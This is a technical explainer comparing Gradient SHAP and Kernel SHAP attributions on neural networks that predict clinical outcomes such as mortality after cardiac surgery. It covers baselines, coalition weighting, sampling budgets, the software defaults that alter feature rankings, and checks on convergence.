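# Gradient SHAP and Kernel SHAP on neural networks: when their feature rankings agree

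## What the two methods are asked to do

Gradient SHAP and Kernel SHAP each explain a machine-learning model's prediction by dividing it among the input features. The number each feature receives is called its attribution, and ordering the features by the size of their attributions gives a ranking. Medical researchers publish such rankings to show which measurements drive a neural network's estimate of a patient's risk. Both methods belong to the SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) family and divide the same total, but they can rank the features differently for the same patient and network.

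### A network that predicts death after heart surgery

Kao, Wu and Yeh (2026), in *Optimizing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction After Cardiac Surgery*, trained several models to predict which patients would die in hospital after open-heart surgery. Their data covered 6,941 intensive-care admissions at one Boston hospital, 76 of which ended in death. They kept 17 of the 68 variables recorded on the first day, including the lowest bicarbonate level, the highest lactate level, the pulmonary artery pressure and whether the patient needed a ventilator. The best model on those 17 variables was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network of fully connected layers. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 92% of the time. Park, Baik and colleagues (2025), in *Development and external validation of an artificial intelligence model for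 predicting mortality*, also trained an MLP, among other models, on similar hospital data, including vital signs, dozens of blood tests and medical history.

An MLP turns a row of patient values into a risk in stages. Each layer consists of units, and each unit multiplies the numbers coming from the layer before by its own weights, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. In symbols, layer $l$ computes

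$$h^{(l)} = g\left(W^{(l)}h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right),$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the patient's row, $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights, $b^{(l)}$ the biases, and $g$ is the activation. A common choice of $g$ is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which passes positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the activation, any stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum. With it, the output can bend, and the effect of one measurement can depend on the level of another.

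The last layer of a two-outcome model usually produces one number, the log-odds $z$ of the outcome. The sigmoid function converts $z$ into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%. Kao and colleagues show one patient with a predicted 94.4% risk of death, or log-odds of about 2.8.

A network small enough to work by hand needs only two features and three ReLU units. Let $x_1$ be lactate and $x_2$ pulmonary artery pressure, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let the log-odds be

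$$z = -4 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

The weights are invented. The third unit stays at zero until the lactate and pressure values together exceed 1, so it contributes only when both are jointly high. Its contribution is an interaction, a part of the output that no sum of one-feature terms can reproduce.

### Dividing one prediction

A patient with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.6$ has log-odds of 0.6, a risk of about 65%. We can say how much of that is due to lactate only once we have chosen what to compare the patient with. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) therefore define an attribution relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. They reason that people who blame a cause implicitly imagine the situation without it.

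Choosing a baseline for patient data is difficult because an MLP needs a number for every input and has no setting for "lactate absent". The obvious choice, a row of zeros, is often a poor one. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. A male patient's gender receives an attribution of 0 when men are coded as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model that codes men as 1, even though the patient and the prediction are the same. Kao and colleagues rescaled their numerical variables to the range 0 to 1, so a row of zeros in their data would describe a patient with the lowest value of pH, bicarbonate and every other numerical variable at once.

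The usual remedy is to compare the patient with many reference rows, called the background data, and average the results. The background data are typically a sample of real patients. Attributions should then sum to the patient's prediction minus the average prediction over the background data, a property called completeness. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, give the example of a patient whose risk is 15% when the average is 10%. Age adds 2 percentage points, blood pressure adds 4, and current medication subtracts 1.

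This average is the model's average prediction, which need not be close to the true event rate. Kao and colleagues added synthetic deaths to their training data so that the network would not learn to predict survival for everyone. Of the validation patients, 1.1% died, but the MLP's mean squared error (Brier score) was 0.096, which is arithmetically possible only if its average predicted risk was above 8%. Attributions computed against those patients would explain how far each prediction is from that inflated average.

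With a baseline in place, the division can begin. A coalition is a subset of features that keep the patient's own values while the rest take baseline values. Two features make four coalitions. Using zeros as the baseline, purely for ease of arithmetic, the small network gives:

| Features keeping the patient's values | Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | −4.0 |
| Lactate | (1, 0) | −3.0 |
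| Pressure | (0, 0.6) | −2.8 |
| Both | (1, 0.6) | 0.6 |

The total to divide is 0.6 − (−4.0) = 4.6. Lactate's contribution depends on when it enters. It raises the log-odds by 1.0 if it enters first and by 3.4, from −2.8 to 0.6, if it enters after pressure. Its Shapley value is the average over the possible orders, (1.0 + 3.4)/2 = 2.2. Pressure contributes 1.2 if it enters first and 3.6 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is 2.4. The two values sum to 4.6, as they should, and pressure ranks first by a small margin. The interaction accounts for 2.4 of the total, which the Shapley values split equally between the two features.

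For $d$ features, write $v(S)$ for the model's output when the features in coalition $S$ keep the patient's values. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds on joining $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. For two features both weights are 1/2, which is the average just taken. For 17 features, coalitions of each size from 0 to 16 carry a combined weight of 1/17, so feature $i$ joining an empty coalition counts as much as all the ways it can join a group of eight.

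When there are many background rows, $v(S)$ is the average output over hybrid rows, each with the patient's values for the features in $S$ and one background row's values for the others. Chen and colleagues point out that this gives the same result as computing Shapley values against each background row separately and averaging them. Seventeen features make 131,072 coalitions, so with 100 background rows an exact calculation for one patient takes about 13 million hybrid rows. The original 68 variables make about $3 \times 10^{20}$ coalitions, so any practical method has to estimate the Shapley values.

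Filling in absent features from background rows is only one way to define a Shapley value. Another sets $v(S)$ to the expected output given the known values, so that a patient's high lactate also changes what one assumes about bicarbonate. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) compared several such definitions and found that they can give very different attributions. On data from 442 diabetes patients, they fitted a linear model that ignored seven of its ten variables. Using conditional expectations gave the seven ignored variables non-zero attributions, while replacing absent features with baseline values gave them zero. Chen and colleagues class Kernel SHAP, in its usual form, among the methods that fill in from background rows, so that definition is the relevant one when comparing it with Gradient SHAP.

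### From one patient to many

A local ranking orders the features for one patient by absolute attribution, so a measurement that lowers the patient's risk ranks as high as one that raises it by the same amount.

A global ranking covers a whole group. The standard recipe, used for instance by Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, averages the absolute attributions over $n$ patients:

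$$\bar{\phi}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \left|\phi_i^{\ell}\right|,$$

where $\phi_i^{\ell}$ is the attribution of feature $i$ for patient $\ell$. The absolute value has to come before the average. A feature that adds 0.4 to the log-odds of half the patients and subtracts 0.4 from the other half would otherwise score zero, although it matters for every one of them.

Local and global rankings can differ even when the method stays the same. In Kao and colleagues' global ranking, the top three features were minimum bicarbonate, ventilator use and mean pulmonary artery pressure. For their patient with the 94.4% risk, the leading contributions came from pulmonary artery pressure, ventilation and lactate. A comparison of Gradient SHAP with Kernel SHAP therefore has to match local rankings with local rankings, or global rankings with global rankings over the same patients. Agreement at one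 level does not guarantee agreement at the other. If one method places lactate higher than the other does for some patients and lower for others, the differences may cancel in the average.

Small differences in attribution can also decide a global ranking. *Dynamic evolution of readmission risk factors across short-, medium-, and long-term horizons* (2026) reports mean absolute attributions from a neural network that predicted 30-day readmission in people with type 2 diabetes. Age scored 0.0112, length of stay 0.0106 and chronic lung disease 0.0044. Only 0.0006 separates the first two, while lung disease is 0.0062 behind length of stay. Two methods could therefore rank age and length of stay in opposite orders while agreeing on nearly everything a clinician would care about.

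### Where the methods came from

Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953 as a rule for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game. Several researchers had already applied it to model predictions when Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that six existing explanation methods all used a constant plus one number per feature. Within that form, only the Shapley values satisfy all three of these conditions: the terms add up to the prediction, missing features receive nothing, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every coalition (subset of features). The same paper introduced Kernel SHAP, which estimates the values by a weighted regression on the model's outputs for many coalitions.

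Gradient SHAP comes from a different branch of the theory. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, none of whom matters individually. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues applied the corresponding cost-sharing rule to neural networks and called the method integrated gradients. It accumulates the network's gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input, along a straight line from a single baseline to the patient's data. Erion and colleagues then replaced the single baseline with an average over background rows to produce expected gradients. They wanted a method fast enough to use during training to make a network rely on fewer features, and one of their tests used a three-layer network that predicted ten-year survival from 35 items such as age, vital signs and laboratory values.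 The SHAP software library implements expected gradients as GradientExplainer, and Captum, a library for the PyTorch framework, has a version called GradientShap.

Kernel SHAP is model-agnostic. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model that returns a prediction for a row of values, including one that a hospital can query but whose internals it cannot inspect. Gradient SHAP needs derivatives, which rules out random forests and other tree ensembles. ReLU has no derivative at zero, but Sundararajan and colleagues require differentiability only almost everywhere, and networks built from ReLU units meet that condition. An analyst can therefore use either method on an MLP and has to choose between them.

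Clinical papers use different SHAP estimators. *Machine Learning-Based Early Prediction of Gestational Diabetes Using First-Trimester Laboratory Parameters* (2026) applied Kernel SHAP to an MLP with 100 background rows, and explained predictions for only 50 patients because of the computation required. *Fetal health state detection method based on parameters efficient ensembling* (2026) applied Gradient SHAP to a network for tabular fetal-monitoring data, with the whole training set as background. In their methods section, Kao and colleagues give the version of the SHAP library they used but do not name the estimator.

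That omission matters because the two methods can rank features differently even with the same output, the same background data and no sampling error. Both carry the name SHAP and divide the same total, the patient's prediction minus the average background prediction. But completeness fixes only the sum, which leaves 16 numbers free when there are 17 features. The SHAP library's documentation describes integrated gradients as "a bit different from SHAP values" and expected gradients as an adaptation meant to approximate SHAP values. In the small network above, averaging the gradients along the line from the zero baseline to the patient gives 2.5 to lactate and 2.1 to pressure, where the Shapley values were 2.2 and 2.4. Both pairs add up to 4.6, but averaging the gradients puts lactate ahead of pressure, reversing the Shapley order.

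## How Kernel SHAP produces a ranking

Kernel SHAP obtains Shapley values from a regression. Each row of the regression is a coalition, the target is the network's average output for that coalition, and the fitted coefficients are the attributions. The manual page *Kernel SHAP*, for the R package kernelshap, lists the steps. For one patient they are:

1. Draw a set of coalitions and write each as a string of ones and zeros, with a one for every feature that keeps the patient's value.
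2. For each coalition, copy the background data and overwrite the columns marked one with the patient's values.
3. Run the network on these hybrid rows and average the outputs.
4. Regress the averages on the ones and zeros, forcing the coefficients to satisfy completeness.
5. Read off the coefficients.

Sorting the coefficients by absolute size gives the local ranking. Steps 2 and 3 compute the coalition value $v(S)$ from the previous section,

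$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} f\left(x_S, b_{\bar S}\right),$$

where $f$ is the network's output, $B$ is the background data, and $x_S$ and $b_{\bar S}$ are the values taken from the patient and from background row $b$.

The two-feature network from the previous section illustrates the whole procedure. The patient still has lactate 1 and pressure 0.6, but the background now has two rows: the zero row used before and a patient with lactate 0.4 and pressure 0.2.

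| Features keeping the patient's values | Log-odds with row (0, 0) | Log-odds with row (0.4, 0.2) | Average, $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Lactate | −3.0 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| Pressure | −2.8 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Lactate alone raises the average by 1.2 and pressure alone raises it by 1.0, so the regression would like coefficients of 1.2 and 1.0. Those add up to 2.2, and completeness demands 4.2. The missing 2.0 is the interaction. Both one-feature coalitions carry the same weight, so the least-squares fit raises each coefficient by 1.0, to 2.2 for lactate and 2.0 for pressure. These are the exact Shapley values. (Against the zero row alone pressure ranked first, so the choice of background rows matters too.)

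### Why the weights give Shapley values

With more than two features, the coalitions need unequal weights. For $d$ features, Kernel SHAP minimises

$$\sum_{0<|S|<d} w(|S|)\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i - \bigl[v(S)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]\Bigr)^2, \qquad w(s)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)},$$

subject to the completeness constraint. With four features, a coalition of one has weight 3/(4 × 1 × 3) = 0.25, a coalition of two has 3/(6 × 2 × 2) = 0.125, and a coalition of three has 0.25 again. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, which is another way of imposing completeness. Some programs simply plug in a large number. A brute-force notebook in the SHAP documentation uses 10,000.

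The gap between the largest and smallest coalition weights grows quickly with the number of features. With 17 features, a coalition of one weighs about 6,400 times as much as a coalition of eight. A coalition of one isolates a feature's effect when it enters first, and a coalition of 16 isolates the missing feature's effect when it enters last. A coalition of eight mixes eight effects, so it is weak evidence about any one of them. There are also 24,310 coalitions of eight and only 17 of one. Since the Shapley formula gives each size the same combined weight, a coalition of a rarer size gets more weight.

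It is less obvious that a weighted straight-line fit should reproduce Shapley values exactly, interactions included. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, trace the result to work on cooperative games from 1988 and give a full proof. A short version compares two features, $i$ and $j$. Take any coalition $T$ that contains neither. Adding $i$ to it and adding $j$ to it produce two coalitions of equal size, and therefore of equal weight. At the minimum of the sum above, shifting a little attribution from $j$ to $i$ must leave the sum unchanged to first order. Writing out that condition, the fitted contributions of the features in $T$ appear once on each side and cancel, which leaves

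$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})}{\binom{d-2}{|T|}}.$$

Subtracting one feature's Shapley value from the other's, using the definition in the previous section, gives the same expression. The differences between features are therefore the same in both sets of attributions. The completeness constraint also gives both sets the same total, so they must be identical.

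The formula also shows how Kernel SHAP orders two features that both raise the risk. It ranks higher the one that raises the output more, on average, when each is added separately to the same coalitions of other features. The average is taken first over coalitions of each size and then over sizes.

### Spending a limited budget

All of this assumes that the regression uses every coalition, and 30 features have about 1.07 billion of them. By default, the SHAP library uses $2d + 2048$ coalitions, which is 2,108 for 30 features, or about one in 509,000. Each coalition needs one network evaluation per background row, so 100 background rows require 210,800 evaluations for one patient and about 211 million for a thousand patients.

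The library uses only part of this budget for random sampling. According to *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2024), which examined the code of version 0.46.0, the library starts with coalitions of size 1 and $d-1$ and includes all of them if the budget is large enough that random draws would be expected to hit each one at least once. It then does the same for sizes 2 and $d-2$, and so on inwards. When the budget no longer suffices, it samples from the remaining sizes, choosing a size with probability proportional to its total kernel weight and then a random coalition of that size.

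With 30 features and the default budget, this rule includes all 60 coalitions of sizes 1 and 29, which hold about 26% of the total kernel weight. Kernel SHAP uses 2,048 random draws to sample the coalitions that hold the other 74%. For a 17-feature model like the one Kao and colleagues built, the rule includes all 306 coalitions of sizes 1, 2, 15 and 16, which hold a larger share of the weight, 48%.

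Sampling makes the coefficients random, so a rerun with a different seed can change the ranking. The regression imposes completeness on any sample, so attributions that add up to the right total are not evidence that enough coalitions were sampled.

Averaging over patients does not remove estimation error from a global ranking, because the global score averages absolute values and so positive and negative errors cannot cancel. Suppose a feature has no effect on the network, but its estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the errors are roughly normal, its mean absolute attribution will be about 0.016, however many patients the analyst includes. The feature can then outrank one with a small but real effect.

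### The ten-feature default

One remedy for such noise is to set small coefficients to zero. KernelExplainer, the SHAP library's implementation of Kernel SHAP, does this with the lasso, a regression that penalises the absolute size of its coefficients and so reduces the weaker ones to exactly zero. The `l1_reg` setting controls this step. According to the SHAP documentation, its default changed in version 0.47.0 from `"auto"` to `"num_features(10)"`, which keeps the top ten features in each explanation. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date that version to 5 March 2025 and do not list the change, so an analyst could easily upgrade without noticing it.

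Kernel SHAP's default feature selection affects the ranking more than any other default. It leaves at most 10 features with nonzero attributions, so with 40 features, at least 30 tie at zero for every patient, and the sorting routine determines their order. Gradient SHAP has no selection step, so comparing full rankings under default settings will show disagreement over most of the list even if the underlying attributions are close.

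A global ranking can hide the limit of ten features per patient, because different patients keep different features and more than ten may end up with scores above zero. The scores are still distorted, since each is roughly the share of patients for whom the feature made the top ten, multiplied by the average size of its attribution in those patients. This lowers the scores of features with small but widespread effects.

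Suppose one of the 40 features, a routine blood test, shifts every patient's log-odds by 0.05, up for half and down for the rest, while at least ten other features always have larger attributions. A rare diagnosis adds 0.38 to the log-odds of the 5% of patients who have it and subtracts 0.02 from everyone else's. With exact Shapley values, the blood test has a mean absolute attribution of 0.05 and the diagnosis 0.038, so the blood test ranks higher. Under the default, the blood test is never in the top ten and scores zero. The diagnosis is in the top ten only for patients who have it and scores about 0.019, so it now ranks higher. A reader would conclude that the network ignores the blood test, even though the network uses it for every patient.

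Selecting ten features also changes their attributions, because the ten coefficients must still sum to the full total. When all coalitions are used, the argument about swapping $i$ and $j$ applies to any two selected features, so the difference between their attributions stays the same. The fit therefore divides the sum of the discarded attributions equally among the ten. If that sum is 0.30 in log-odds, each of the ten gains 0.03. Two features with exact attributions of 0.10 and −0.12 then get 0.13 and −0.09, which reverses their order by absolute size. With sampled coalitions, the shift is approximately the same.

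Older versions also selected features. Under `"auto"`, the library used the Akaike information criterion, which trades goodness of fit against the number of features kept, whenever it had evaluated less than 20% of the possible coalitions. With the default budget, this happens when there are 14 or more features. The number of features kept then depended on the data, so two published rankings from the same kind of model may contain different numbers of zeros only because they used different library versions. Chen and colleagues note that regularising the regression adds bias while reducing variance.

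Passing `l1_reg=0` to the `shap_values` function switches the selection off. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, which documents a wrapper around KernelExplainer, lists both `0` and `False` as values that disable it. Setting `l1_reg="num_features(40)"`, where 40 is the full number of features, should have the same effect. An analyst can check the setting by counting each patient's non-zero attributions. If no patient has more than ten, the default is probably still active. Removing the selection brings back the sampling noise it suppressed, so the number of coalitions, `nsamples`, should usually go up too.

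### Captum's version

Captum also implements Kernel SHAP, but without a lasso step and with far fewer samples by default. The default is 25 in the function signature of *KernelShap*, although the parameter's description gives 50. In the source code, two of the 25 samples are the full and empty coalitions, each with a weight of 1,000,000 to enforce completeness. Captum draws the other 23 at random, without enumerating all coalitions of any size, and fits an ordinary linear regression. These 23 each have a weight of 1 because the kernel already determines how often each coalition size is drawn.

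With 30 features, 25 equations cannot determine 30 coefficients and an intercept, so infinitely many sets of attributions fit the sampled outputs equally well. The set that the software returns depends on its solver as well as the network. With 17 features, there are barely enough equations. On average, about seven of the 23 random coalitions have size 1 or 16. There are 34 possible coalitions of those sizes, so most features are never tested alone. A ranking from these settings is too unreliable for a clinical paper.

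If the user supplies no baseline, Captum replaces absent features with zeros. It takes one baseline row per patient and has no built-in way to average over background data. The analyst can run it once for each background row and average the attributions. As the previous section explained, this estimates the same Shapley values as averaging the outputs. With 100 background rows and 2,108 samples per run, this again takes 210,800 evaluations.

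### Getting more from each evaluation

The improvement that takes the least compute is paired sampling, which Covert and Lee (2020) proposed in *Improving KernelSHAP*. Whenever the algorithm draws a coalition, it also evaluates the complement, the coalition of all the features left out. Each feature then appears in exactly one coalition of every pair, so all features appear equally often.

Pairing also removes the sampling error from two-feature interactions, once there are enough different pairs to determine the coefficients. Completeness fixes the sum of the fitted values for a coalition and its complement, whatever the coefficients are, so only the difference between the pair's two outputs can affect the regression. If lactate and pressure interact and both are in the same coalition, that difference includes the full interaction, which the Shapley values split equally between the two features.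 If the pair separates them, neither output includes the interaction, and the two halves cancel in the fitted difference. RDocumentation's page on kernelshap notes that the package's sampling versions match its exact ones for models with interactions of order two at most. The remaining error comes only from interactions among three or more features. An MLP can contain many of those, so for a real network pairing usually reduces the noise without removing it.

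*Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing lowers the variance of the estimates, and in a worked example there, 256 samples gave very accurate results on average. Chen and colleagues compared estimators on boosted-tree models, for which they could compute the true Shapley values. Paired Kernel SHAP converged fastest with 10 and 79 features. With 280, it did worse than adaptive methods, which estimate each feature separately and take more samples for the noisier ones. Chen and colleagues suspected that irrelevant features were responsible, since their contributions can be estimated with few samples. When they added 100 features with no effect to the 10-feature data, convergence slowed, but it slowed least for the adaptive methods.

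The SHAP library already pairs most of its random draws, but Olsen and Jullum found one exception in version 0.46.0. When the number of features is even, the code does not pair coalitions that contain exactly half of them, and they could not tell whether this was deliberate. They also found that the library adds avoidable noise by weighting sampled coalitions by how often they were drawn. A coalition drawn twice counts twice as much as one of the same size drawn once, although the two should count equally. Olsen and Jullum replace the count with its expected value for a coalition drawn at least once. In simulations with known Shapley values, their best variant needed 5% to 50% fewer coalitions than the library's method for the same accuracy. Those simulations used conditional Shapley values, but the change affects only how coalitions are chosen and weighted, so it also applies to the version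 that fills in absent features from background rows.

Musco and Witter question the sampling probabilities. Drawing coalitions in proportion to the kernel weight is a heuristic. Regression theory offers a better-founded choice, the leverage score, which measures how much a single row can influence the fit. Musco and Witter proved that, once the completeness constraint is built in, a coalition's leverage score depends only on its size $s$ and is proportional to $1/\binom{d}{s}$. Sampling by leverage therefore means picking a size from 1 to $d-1$ with equal probability, then picking a random coalition of that size. With 30 features, this selects size 1 or 29 about 7% of the time, compared with 26% when sizes follow the kernel, so more of the samples come from the middle sizes. The regression then reweights the samples so that it still estimates the same Shapley values.

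Leverage SHAP is guaranteed, with high probability, to fit the coalition values almost as well as the exact Shapley values do, using a number of evaluations that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. In the paper's experiments, it had about half the error of the SHAP library's optimised Kernel SHAP. The advantage was largest when there were few evaluations relative to the number of features and when the coalition values were noisy. Clinical models with dozens of inputs and a small background sample often meet both conditions.

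An analyst who must use ordinary Kernel SHAP can still measure the remaining error. The R package kernelshap samples in rounds and stops when the largest standard error falls below 0.5% of the range between the patient's highest and lowest attributions. If those attributions run from −0.5 to 1.5, the tolerance is 0.01, and two features whose attributions differ by 0.005 have no reliable order. The package returns the standard errors and records whether each patient's estimates converged, so an analyst can mark such ties.

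With few features, sampling is unnecessary. By default, kernelshap enumerates every coalition for up to eight features, and its manual advises against going beyond ten. The SHAP library's default budget covers every coalition for up to 11 features. At 11, the budget is 2,070, and there are 2,046 coalitions besides the empty and full ones. `l1_reg` must also be turned off in that case, because its default keeps only ten features and would set one of the 11 attributions to zero.

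## How Gradient SHAP produces a ranking

Gradient SHAP changes all the features together instead of using coalitions. It moves in a straight line from a background row to the patient's row and measures how strongly the output responds to each input along the way. With a single baseline, this is integrated gradients.

A gradient taken only at the patient's own values can miss an effect completely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is 0, so an attribution based only on the gradient there would be 0, even though the feature raised the output by 1. The average derivative between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives the correct attribution of 1.

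For a patient $x$ and a baseline $b$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,b) = (x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(b+a(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,da,$$

where $a$ is the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient.

In the two-feature network, the patient has lactate 1 and pressure 0.6. On the line from the zero row, the third unit starts to respond when $1.6a$ exceeds 1, which is 62.5% of the way along. Before that point the derivatives are 1 for lactate and 2 for pressure, and after it they are 5 and 6. Their averages along the line are 2.5 and 3.5. Multiplying these by the distances, 1 and 0.6, gives the attributions already quoted, 2.5 and 2.1.

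These add up to the change in output, 4.6, because of the chain rule. The rate at which the output changes along the line is the sum of the features' derivatives, each multiplied by that feature's distance:

$$\frac{d}{da}f\bigl(b+a(x-b)\bigr)=\sum_i (x_i-b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $f(x)-f(b)$ on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right. The argument requires a continuous output, which ReLU networks have.

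Any smooth path between the two rows would give the same total. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal attributions to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. Shapley values do this too, but they split the effects of interactions between features differently.

### Averaging over background rows

To average over background rows as well as positions on the line, Erion and colleagues write expected gradients as a single expectation:

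$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{b,\,a}\left[(x_i-b_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(b+a(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

with $b$ drawn at random from the background data and $a$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. These attributions satisfy completeness.

Writing it this way means that the software does not have to work out a full integral for every background row. For each patient, it repeats these steps:

1. Pick a background row $b$ at random.
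2. Pick a position $a$ at random between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the point $b + a(x-b)$.
4. Run the network on that point and compute the derivative of the output with respect to every input.
5. Multiply each derivative by the patient's value minus the background value.

The attribution is the average of the step 5 results over all draws. Step 4 needs only one backward pass through the network, however many features there are.

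For the small network with the two background rows from the previous section, a draw has four possible results:

| Background row | Position $a$ | Chance | Lactate | Pressure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Below 0.625 | 31.25% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| (0, 0) | Above 0.625 | 18.75% | 5.0 | 3.6 | 8.6 |
| (0.4, 0.2) | Below 0.4 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| (0.4, 0.2) | Above 0.4 | 30% | 3.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 |

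The average of these results, weighted by their probabilities, is 2.27 for lactate and 1.93 for pressure, which add up to the required 4.2. Kernel SHAP gave 2.2 and 2.0, so both methods rank lactate first here. No single draw is close to the correct values for both features, and half of the possible results rank pressure first.

### How many draws are enough

If the results of single draws for feature $i$ have standard deviation $s_i$, the average of $R$ draws has a standard error of

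$$\mathrm{SE}_i = \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{R}}.$$

*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the variance of a Monte Carlo average over $R$ draws falls in proportion to $1/R$, while the computation grows linearly with $R$. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many draws.

The default number of draws is 200 in the SHAP library's GradientExplainer, 5 in Captum's GradientShap and, according to innsight's *Expected Gradients*, 50 in the R package innsight. By default, innsight also ignores the last activation, so it explains the log-odds for a network with a sigmoid output. If the analyst supplies no background data, it uses a row of zeros.

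In the small network, lactate's standard deviation is 1.62, so its standard error is 0.11 with 200 draws and 0.72 with 5. The reliability of the ranking depends on the error in the difference between two features. Both features use the same draws, so their errors partly cancel. The difference between lactate and pressure is 0.34, with a standard error of 0.04 after 200 draws, so the order is secure. With five draws, pressure ranks first in about 14% of runs. If the true difference were 0.05 and the draws varied as much, the difference would reach twice its standard error after about 600 draws.

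A feature that doesn't affect the network's output has a derivative of zero everywhere, so Gradient SHAP gives it exactly zero in every draw. Sampled Kernel SHAP can give the same feature a small non-zero attribution. This difference alone can make the two rankings disagree at the bottom.

Fixing the random seed makes a ranking repeatable but no more accurate. GradientExplainer has a `return_variances` option, but its documentation does not explain whether the variances refer to single draws or to their average. Rerunning with several seeds measures the noise more directly.

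Some models need very few draws. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026) reports stable results from two or three points on each line when explaining the settings an optimiser recommended for an ore-crushing machine. The model was smooth, and each explanation used a single baseline, so there was no variation between background rows to average out. Erion and colleagues needed only one draw per patient in each training step because training averages over many steps, but an explanation of a single patient lacks that averaging.

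The points can also be evenly spaced instead of random. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of its exact value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. In *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which tests a variant of the method, the error in the total roughly halved each time the number of steps doubled. Doubling the number of random draws reduces the standard error by only 29%. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error from evenly spaced steps. The bound is larger when the gradient changes faster along the line.

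The drawback is that every background row needs its own set of points. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a language model, used 512 points for most of its 128 reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five, a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations. Gradient SHAP's default of 200 random draws takes 200 gradient evaluations per patient, compared with 210,800 network evaluations for Kernel SHAP's default with 30 features and 100 background rows.

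### Checking the total

Kernel SHAP forces its attributions to sum to the correct total, but Gradient SHAP does not. The gap between the sum of Gradient SHAP's attributions and that total is therefore useful for checking whether there were enough draws. In the small network, the gap after 200 draws is typically about 0.19, or 4% of the total. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) recommends reporting this gap alongside standard errors and a fixed seed.

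Captum can return the gap, which it calls the convergence delta, but only as one value per draw. A single value means little. With the zero row as baseline, the correct total is 4.6, but a single draw gives either 2.2 or 8.6. Captum's README suggests averaging the values for each input, but the average covers only the background rows that Captum drew. With 5 draws from 100 background rows, it leaves out at least 95. A full check compares the sum of the attributions with the patient's prediction minus the average prediction over all the background data.

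A large gap shows that something is wrong, but individual attributions can be inaccurate even when the gap is small, because errors in different features can cancel out. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for integrated gradients with evenly spaced steps, the gap equals the integration error in the sum of the attributions.

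Suppose a model's log-odds are 4 × lactate × (systolic − diastolic pressure), with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. The baseline is all zeros and the patient's values are all ones. The two pressures rise together along the line between them, so the output is 0 throughout. The exact attributions are +2 for systolic pressure, −2 for diastolic and 0 for lactate. A single draw at position $a$ on the line gives $+4a$, $-4a$ and 0. At $a = 0.1$, the two pressures get +0.4 and −0.4, a fifth of their correct size, but the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output is still exactly zero.

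Similar cancellation occurs in real networks. *IDGI* (2023) points out that each step along the line includes a direction that adds nothing to the output but still changes the attributions. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) found that an image classifier's attributions were often dominated by gradients from the part of the line where the output had nearly levelled off. Those gradients barely affect the total, so we can't tell from the gap whether the software has averaged them well.

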